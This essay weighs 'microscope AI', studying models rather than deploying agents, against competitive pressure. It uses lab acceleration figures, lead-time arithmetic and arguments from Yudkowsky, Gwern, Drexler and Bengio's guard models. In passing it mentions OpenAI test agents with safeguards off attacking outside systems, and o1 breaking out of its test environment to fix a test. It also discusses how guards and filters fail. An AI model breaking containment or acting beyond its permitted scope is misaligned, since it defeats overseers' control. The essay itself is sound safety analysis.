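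The agents were also working under unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the agents' full ability. It had also unintentionally given many of them tasks they could not complete. The 198 tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that it uses in its products, the tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. These are the company's own preliminary results.

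A developer who practised only microscope AI might still want to run tests like this one, because thieves could steal the model and use it as an agent. The most direct way to learn what they could do with it is to try it. But the developer could do this with far fewer agents, on isolated computers, and without releasing a product.

Such restraint would have to be widespread to help defenders much. PaperCut's customers had to defend themselves against a person who chose to use agents. Hugging Face's staff downloaded a model strong enough to analyse the attack, and criminals can download such a model too. OpenAI expects attackers to copy and improve on what its agents did.

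## Keeping up with a developer that deploys its models

A developer that gave up agents would cause fewer emergencies like the one at Hugging Face, but its competitors could keep using agents to build better models. The deadline here is when a competitor overtakes the developer.

Hubinger suggested in 2020 that AI research might suit microscope AI because it depends on a small number of high-quality decisions. A research director choosing the design of the next large model could spend a week studying what the last one learned, since training the next one will take much longer. In 2026, however, agents do a large part of the work between such decisions.

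### What people decide and what agents do

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports Hubinger. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up very little of the text the agents produce. That measure may understate the agents' influence, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program.

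But by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In January the agents mostly wrote code. Researchers have since given them much more troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments, and one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems. The agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

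Anthropic uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large chunks under close direction. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

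About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. Spending one second on each decision would have taken about 1,700 people working full-time for the month. Instead, software screens every action, and about 50 cases a week reach a human.

AI research therefore includes both work that Hubinger thought would suit microscope AI and work he thought would not, namely low-level decisions too numerous for people to make. Microscope AI could help the research director choose a design, but it would not write the code to test that design or restart an experiment that crashed overnight.

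A developer committed to human understanding could still let a model draft code, as long as a researcher worked out why the code was correct before running it. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic. The company would be much slower if its staff had to understand everything its agents now do from a general instruction.

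### How much faster research has become

The laboratories measured all of this themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

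The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of pace. The tasks that Claude leads may be the easy ones, and a company could automate a quarter of its research without finishing its next model much sooner. Staff surveys are no better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

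The best outside check came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though that number is also very uncertain.

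These estimates are higher than earlier ones. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, excluding the newest unreleased models. METR thinks the company's public risk report in August understated what was happening, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

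Anthropic's staff report gains much larger than a doubling. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, Amdahl's law would limit the effect on the company as a whole, because faster coding does not make a training run finish sooner.

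The doubling itself could be an overestimate. It comes from a benchmark index made up of tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot fully examine the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

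### How long a lead would last

According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah thought that if interpretability tools were really good and the largest AI coalition had a strong lead over the next largest, it might be able to stick with microscopes "for quite some time", even though the method is slower. It could use that time to work out how to make agents safe, or to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position that no rival could challenge.

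Suppose the leader is L months ahead, measured by how long it would need to make that much progress at its own pace without agents. A rival that uses agents moves r times as fast. After t months the leader has gained t months of progress and the rival r × t, so the rival draws level when

L + t = r × t, which gives t = L / (r − 1)

A developer with a 12-month lead stays ahead for 24 months if its rival moves 1.5 times as fast, and for 12 months if the rival moves twice as fast.

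Some of Anthropic's acceleration has causes other than AI that a developer without agents might share, so METR's doubling does not mean that r is 2. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without the extra help from AI. A company with that help then moves about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2) as one without it. The same calculation with METR's low and high figures gives about 1.2 and 2.1.

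| Lead (L) | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.7 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 30 months | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 60 months | 24 months | 17 months | 12 months |

The true ratio could be higher, because Anthropic was already using some AI in the earlier period. It could also be lower if the leader kept using the kinds of AI help its staff can understand.

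The formula also assumes that the rival never speeds up. If the rival started at 1.5 times the leader's pace and that multiple rose by 0.05 every month, a 12-month lead would last 14 months instead of 24. Such a speedup is a serious possibility. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, though it is not confident about that. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude could be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and automation could be close to complete by the end of that year.

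Finally, the formula assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the leader published its methods, or somebody stole its model, the lead could quickly disappear.

A cautious leader would want to keep part of its lead. Suppose it wants to be five months ahead when it starts using agents, so that it can test them without rushing. With a 12-month lead and r at 1.7, it could stay with microscopes for (12 − 5)/0.7, or 10 months. It would have to learn how to make agents safe in that time, and nobody knows whether 10 months would be enough.

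A developer might gain time by holding back only its most capable model for study while older models, which people understand better, do the routine work. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, which it feared might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that the computing allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% during the following week, but that work with other models used about 85% of the computing this freed. These figures don't show whether research advanced as quickly.

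### How large the leads are now

Public evidence suggests no company has the kind of lead Olah had in mind. Stanford HAI (2026) reports scores from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Alibaba had 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424.

The scores work as in chess, where a gap of G points implies that the stronger side wins with probability

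1 / (1 + 10^(−G/400))

Voters would therefore prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61%. The best closed model, which only its developer can run, led the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

None of these gaps is measured in months, and they are hard to convert into months. Models whose answers people prefer almost equally often could still differ greatly in research ability. The scores also cover only released models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A company can therefore be further ahead, or less far behind, than its public models suggest.

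Even a gap measured in months would need converting into months of progress without agents. Suppose both companies use agents and the second would reach the leader's current level in three months. At r = 1.7, the leader would need about five months to make the same progress without agents, so L is 5 and the lead lasts about seven months.

But Olah wrote about a coalition, which could have a longer lead than any one of its members. If the four companies at the top of the March rankings had acted together, their nearest rival would have been Alibaba, 54 points behind the leader instead of 8. They would also have had to keep their methods from everyone else.

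The gap is larger for a developer that is already behind. If it needs six months to reach the leader's current level and the leader moves 1.7 times as fast, then a year later it will need more than 14 months to reach the leader's new level.

### Speed from understanding

Olah had another reason to think that a method that looks slower might compete. Researchers mostly improve models by trying many changes and keeping those that score well. He hoped for "deliberate design", in which they use interpretability to learn why a model works and apply that knowledge to building the next one. For example, if they understood why a model fails at long calculations, they might fix the cause directly instead of testing many guesses.

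He accepted that this would probably speed up AI capabilities, which he saw as a downside. The main question for him was whether designers who understood their models could beat automated searches for better designs. If they could, progress would speed up, but researchers would also come to expect an explanation of how a model works, which he thought would help considerably with safety. If they could not, interpretability would not speed up progress but would still be useful for auditing.

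In 2026, deliberate design has to compete with tens of thousands of agents that write code and run experiments. There is little evidence that it can keep up, beyond small cases such as the decision tree that helped researchers improve the training of a neural job scheduler.

Interpretability could be contributing more to Anthropic's speedup than outsiders can see. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company withheld details of what is driving the speedup because they are commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR found that AI use explains most of the acceleration, so other causes can explain only a limited part of it, but agents may also be helping researchers understand models faster.

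Deliberate design would help the leader more if it could keep its insights secret. Suppose that understanding makes the leader 1.3 times as fast. Against a rival with a pace of 1.7, a 12-month lead would last 12/(1.7 − 1.3), or 30 months, instead of 17. But if the rival learned the same insights and also became 1.3 times as fast, its pace would be 2.2. The lead would then last only about 13 months, because both companies would be progressing faster and the rival would close the same gap sooner.

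This conflicts with Olah's other aim, to persuade the whole field to value understanding. He founded the journal *Distill* partly so that researchers could build careers on such work. Publishing it could make the field safer, but could also shorten the lead that lets a cautious developer wait.

### What falling behind would cost

A developer that only studied its models would lose revenue before any rival caught up, because it would not be selling access to them. It could sell discoveries instead, such as the signs of Alzheimer's disease that Goodfire extracted from Prima Mente's model, but that business is much less established. Customers do pay for models they prefer. Anthropic earned more from its models than any competitor in July, even though it charged more, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'*. Its sales may reflect reputation or good products as well as technical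 ability.

The lost revenue matters to the race because it would have paid for computing and researchers. If a smaller budget cut the leader's pace by a fifth, its 12-month lead over a rival moving at 1.7 times the leader's original pace would last 12/(1.7 − 0.8), or about 13 months, instead of 17. A government or a very patient investor could replace the lost revenue.

The loss of influence is harder to judge. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, though Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. The head of a company a year behind would probably have attracted less attention, and people might have suspected him of wanting time to catch up. But being ahead does not guarantee influence. Anthropic's own models were improving at about twice their earlier rate at the time,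 and some critics called the company's position contradictory. A leading company that had visibly given up agents might have been more convincing.

Developers and governments may worry most about defence. A rival with much better models could find software flaws nobody else knew about, or design weapons that others could not counter in time. Hugging Face's staff analysed the July attack with a freely available model, but a model a year behind might fail to detect a quieter intrusion.

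A microscope developer would at least have a strong model to study, and could use it to look for flaws in its own software before a rival did. It could also run that model as an agent in an emergency, but to do so safely, it would need to have tested the agent before a rival got ahead.

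## Whether microscope AI is insufficient as a strategy

A developer that studies its strongest model but keeps it ready to run as an agent in an emergency has accepted that human understanding is sometimes too slow. Critics can turn this into a general argument that microscope AI is insufficient as a strategy:

1. Some tasks that are necessary for a safe outcome run at machine speed.
2. People cannot get the knowledge those tasks require in advance.
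3. No other system will perform those tasks.
4. A strategy that leaves them undone fails.

The argument works only if a single task satisfies all of the first three premises. Data centres assign jobs at machine speed, but Google's engineers had the formula for doing so beforehand. Developing a vaccine against an unknown virus may require knowledge that nobody can have beforehand, but nobody needs that knowledge within seconds.

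The critic needs only one such task, so a defender of microscope AI has to answer every example. If five unrelated tasks each had a 14% chance of satisfying the premises, the chance that at least one did would be 53%. The chance would be lower for the serious candidates, because most of them involve a rival AI system and would tend to satisfy the premises or fail them together.

### What counts as a safe outcome

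Hubinger wants a safety proposal to substantially reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable irreversible disaster. The Iberian blackout lasted less than a day, so preventing it would not count as necessary by that standard. Stopping an AI that had copied itself around the world or countering an attack by a rival with far better models probably would.

Under a looser standard, such as preventing any outage that puts hospital patients in danger, many more fast tasks count as necessary. But most of these involve familiar events, such as voltage spikes and break-ins to office networks, and engineers can write preset responses for them. Critics who rely on such events will struggle to show that nobody could have prepared, so their many examples are weaker than the few that meet the stricter standard.

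The second premise also requires that people *cannot* get the knowledge in advance, but often they could and don't. Spain, for example, could have installed automatic reactor switches before 2025. A strategy has to work with the preparation people actually do, so a critic might replace "cannot" with "will not". The premise would then cover more tasks, but the objection would be about budgets and institutions. An AI agent might make up for poor preparation, but the organisation that failed to install a switch would have to install the agent.

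### Yudkowsky on plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if people had plenty of time. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argues that survival requires a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the act would have to be.

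People do not know how to carry out such an act today, so an AI that made one possible would have to know things about the world that people do not. Yudkowsky concludes that people could not work out all the consequences of the AI's plan before carrying it out. He writes, "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because they would not know the physics.

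The comparison is a weaker objection to microscope AI than it seems. A teacher could have shown a thirteenth-century craftsman that a gas cools as it expands, and then built up to the machine over several months. Microscope AI is meant to provide such lessons along with the design. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans could explain at least some of them afterwards. If people can learn what the model has learned, they can judge its plan with more than the knowledge they started with.

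Yudkowsky expects the concepts of a powerful AI to be utterly alien, in which case people might never learn to understand them. He also thinks the real world is too complicated for people to foresee what a plan will do. This second objection applies to human plans too. Moderna could not foresee everything its vaccine would do, so doctors tried it on a few volunteers before they gave it to thousands. But nobody could test a plan to burn all the world's GPUs by burning a few first, because the owners would notice.

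Whether microscope AI is insufficient therefore depends largely on whether safety requires one enormous act. If people could reach safety through many smaller steps, such as hardening software or agreeing on limits, they could test each step and correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that no set of weak measures would be enough, because some other developer would build dangerous AI anyway. He applies the same argument to interpretability, saying that if one company discovered that its model was planning to kill people and refused to run it, another company would destroy the world two years later.

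### Gwern on why restraint is unstable

Gwern expects somebody to run agents because they are better in two ways. First, they are better at acting. For example, a person who asks for directions would prefer a car that drove them to the destination. Second, and less obviously, Gwern thinks agents will be more intelligent, because an AI that can act can choose what to learn from.

Suppose a laboratory knows that an alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find its melting point to the nearest degree. If each test shows only whether the alloy melted, testing random temperatures would take roughly a thousand tests. A system that chose each temperature could start at 500, halve the range every time, and finish in ten. In general, if the laboratory will accept an error of ε, the number of tests grows with 1/ε when the temperatures are random and with log(1/ε) when the system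 chooses them. Gwern cites a result of this kind for a toy problem. He also gives the example of AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves in Go and played at a professional level, but became superhuman only after playing against itself.

He concludes that people who restrict themselves to tools will lose to people who use agents, because agents will be better at acting and more intelligent. He allows that laws or the fear of a disaster may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to use them will remain.

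Microscope AI can recover part of the advantage in intelligence. Researchers can study a network that learned by acting, as they did with AlphaZero, but this gives up Hubinger's safeguard that the model performs no optimisation. They can also let a model choose experiments but not carry them out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a non-agentic model that weighs several theories at once and suggests the experiments most likely to tell them apart. If such a model suggested 500 degrees and a technician ran the test, the laboratory would still need only ten tests. Each test would take longer than if a robot ran it, which matters if the model needs a million tests.

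Gwern's argument also makes the third premise less plausible. If agents are too useful to resist, some company will presumably sell agents that defend networks at machine speed. A hospital could buy one even if the most cautious developer refused to make one. The task would then get done, but by the kind of system that microscope AI was supposed to make unnecessary, and the hospital's safety would depend on how well another developer had built it.

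### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes using many AI services with bounded tasks instead of one general agent. According to Gwern, who disagrees with him, Drexler thinks narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler doesn't dismiss the dangers of agents, and the forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

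AI services could do many of the fast tasks. In a company's network, one service might look for unusual logins and another might isolate laptops, with neither able to access the payroll. Each would be a deployed model, but the company could work out in advance the worst that each could do.

That limit holds only if the services stay within their bounds. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. People could also combine harmless services into an agent. The forum comment makes a similar point about tools in general, but adds that almost any research on making AI safe carries the same danger, so the danger is hardly a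 reason to avoid tools in particular.

### Scientist AI as a guard

Bengio and colleagues call their non-agentic model Scientist AI. Besides suggesting experiments, it could act as a guardrail for other AI systems without anyone having to understand each case first. It would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

*AI Safety* (2026), a paper on making whole AI systems trustworthy, uses the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. The model predicts the likely consequences, and other checks and controls surround it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a rule for when to block. Let p₁ be the predicted chance of harm if the action goes ahead and p₀ the chance if it does not. Ordinary software blocks the action if

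log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people set in advance. Suppose α is 1 and a patch would raise the chance of a serious failure from 0.1% to 1%. The left side is about 2.3, so the software blocks the patch.

In an emergency, the same rule can give strange results. If the chance of disaster is already 50% and an action would raise it to 60%, the left side is only about 0.4, so the action goes ahead even though it adds ten percentage points of risk instead of 0.9. Doing nothing is dangerous in many machine-speed tasks, and Bengio and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs separate analysis in such cases.

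Two features of the training are supposed to keep the model from developing goals of its own. The first is that the training data records what people said without treating it as true. If a company has said that its product is safe, the data records that the company said so, and the model has to infer whether the product is safe. It should therefore learn to explain what people say without copying their motives. The second is that nothing in training rewards the model for what happens after people use its predictions. Otherwise, the model might learn to make the world more predictable so that its predictions would be right more often.

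The model can give a probability directly, which is fast, or it can generate possible explanations, judge how likely each one is, and average over them, which is slower but should be more reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe fast answers from neural networks as potentially incoherent and brittle in unfamiliar situations. A guard with half a second to respond might have to rely on the fast answer just when the situation is new. Even so, the guard's delay comes from computing, and faster chips would shorten it. Among non-agentic designs, only microscope AI has to wait for a person to understand.

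However, a model used as a guard can only block actions. When the voltage rose in Spain, something had to connect the reactors, and a guard would not have done that. Engineers could get around this by writing a program that lists ten permitted switching actions, uses the model to predict which is least likely to cause harm, and carries out that action. The whole system would then act at machine speed, although the model would only make predictions. Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build their predictor into an agent in this way.

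### What people give up by deploying the guard

People who rely on a model as a guard are deploying it, even if it can only block. They could still study it beforehand and, the next day, read any explanations it had time to produce. But they would be relying on a claim about how the model had learned, and the evidence for that claim is mostly theoretical.

The 2026 paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. One is that dangerous predictors are very rare among the predictors training could produce, because a dangerous one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or misuse of the model. The paper also sets requirements for preparing the training data but does not provide a finished method.

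An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), tested guards in a very simple game where an agent repeatedly chose between options, some of which could kill it. The main guard prevented every death when the limits on risk were strict, but the agent died often when they were loose. At a limit of 10% per action, the agent died often even with a guard that knew the true risks.

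Risk accumulates over repeated actions. An agent that takes 20 actions with a 10% risk each has only a 12% chance of surviving them all. An agent that acts once a second takes 86,400 actions a day. If every action were as risky as the limit allowed, keeping the daily risk below 1% would require a limit of about one in 8.6 million per action. This is a worst case, because most actions would in practice be much safer than the limit. But a guard would need excellent data to estimate such small risks, and there may be hardly any data on rare disasters. A guard that is good enough for weekly decisions may therefore be inadequate for an agent that acts every second.

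### Strong models to study, weaker ones to act

A developer could combine these approaches by studying its strongest models and deploying only narrower or weaker ones for tasks that cannot wait. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting a deployed AI by restricting what it knows, what it can do and how far ahead it can plan, and by adding a guard. They also suggest distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. They have scientific research in mind, where a small model might inherit some of the large one's ability but know only about chemistry. A grid operator might train a small model for voltage control in the same way.

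People would still have to test the small model, because it can inherit the large one's mistakes. But they could test it on just the one job it does, and they might learn from the large model's internals which situations to try.

The main worry is that attackers will use stronger models than defenders do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful model, and that a guard as capable as the model it oversees would make that model unnecessary. The paper is about guards rather than network defence, but it suggests that a weaker defending model will miss some attacks by a stronger one.

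How much that matters depends on the task. A weak model can disconnect a server without understanding the program running on it, and Hugging Face's freely available model was good enough to analyse the July logs afterwards. A weak defender is more likely to fail when it has to recognise an attack that a stronger model designed to look harmless.

Several barriers in a row can help. If a strong attacker has an 80% chance of getting past each one, it has a 41% chance of getting past four and a 17% chance of getting past eight. But these figures assume the barriers fail independently. An attacker who finds a flaw in software that all eight use may get past them all at once.

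Studying the defenders' strongest model before an attack could make up for some of this. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that the attacker's model could find, and the defenders' deployed model finds 90. The attacker needs only one of the remaining ten. If the strongest model has learned to recognise those ten and people can extract that knowledge, the defenders can fix them too. Later versions of the program would have new flaws that the deployed model misses, so people would have to keep studying the strongest model.

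The strongest model would itself become a target for theft. According to Bengio and colleagues, people could turn a non-agentic model into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal, doing it, and feeding the results back to the model. A thief could do the same, so a developer that deploys only weak models but stores a strong one on a poorly protected server may end up defending itself against that model.

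### Agreements that buy time

Developers or governments could also agree to hold back the most capable agents for a while. Two premises might then become false, because people would have time to get the knowledge they need in advance and engineers would have time to build other systems for the fast tasks.

Suppose defenders need 18 months to study a strong model and fix important software, and a rival will be able to attack in six. An agreement that delays the rival by 12 months would give them time to finish. The agreement could also help afterwards by slowing the arrival of new attackers. Suppose each new generation of models brings new attacks, and defenders need four months to respond. If a generation arrives every three months, they never catch up. If one arrives every 12 months, their defences are out of date a third of the time, by the earlier formula.

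Yudkowsky thinks that restraint by the powerful only postpones the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and AI software halts everywhere. He expects that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. But a delay is enough for preparation if people use it and their work remains useful against later models. Fixing a flaw in a widely used program may help for many years, while learning how one model tends to behave may help for only months.

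Bengio and colleagues think global coordination is the only way out of the race between companies and between countries. They hope coordination will be easier if people can get many of the benefits of AI more safely. Microscope AI could help, because a company that could still study its models and sell the discoveries would lose less by signing an agreement.

However, an agreement that allowed study but banned agents would have a serious weakness. Every developer could keep training stronger models, and anyone who broke the agreement could have an agent running soon afterwards, which would give inspectors little time to react. Limiting the training of new models would reduce how capable such an agent could be, but researchers would also have less to study.

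### Insufficient alone, but possibly worth pursuing

The fourth premise is that a strategy fails if it leaves necessary tasks undone. That is reasonable for a strategy meant to be sufficient by itself. It doesn't show that microscope AI is a waste of effort, because microscope AI could still be useful for other tasks.

Olah never suggested relying on microscopes alone. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists, in order of importance, four ways he thought interpretability could make AI safer. Microscopes came last, and he thought they would probably be uncompetitive. But he pointed out that no universal law compels people to build agents. He thought agents seem inevitable partly because so many people see them as the shortest path to advanced AI.

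Hubinger mentions three ways a safety proposal can help. It can show how to build safe advanced AI, assist with research on making later systems safe, or give its developers a decisive advantage that they use to reduce the danger. Only the third requires microscope AI to outperform competing systems. If researchers used microscope AI to learn how models come to deceive people, it could help them make later systems safe even if another company's agents were much faster.

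Whether studying models is worthwhile also depends on what people give up to do it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, half from fast attacks by rivals and half from people deploying models they do not understand. If studying models halved the second risk, the total would fall to 15%, but the risk from fast attacks would still be 10%. If the developer also gave up agents and fell behind, and this raised the risk from rivals to 14%, the total would be 19%, and most of the benefit would be gone.

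The numbers in this example are invented, but nearly all the harm in it comes from giving up agents, which a developer can avoid while still studying its models. Studying them means paying for researchers and computing, but giving up agents is a much bigger risk. That risk makes the most sense for a developer with a long lead over its rivals or an agreement that binds them, and even then someone has to handle the tasks that cannot wait for human understanding.
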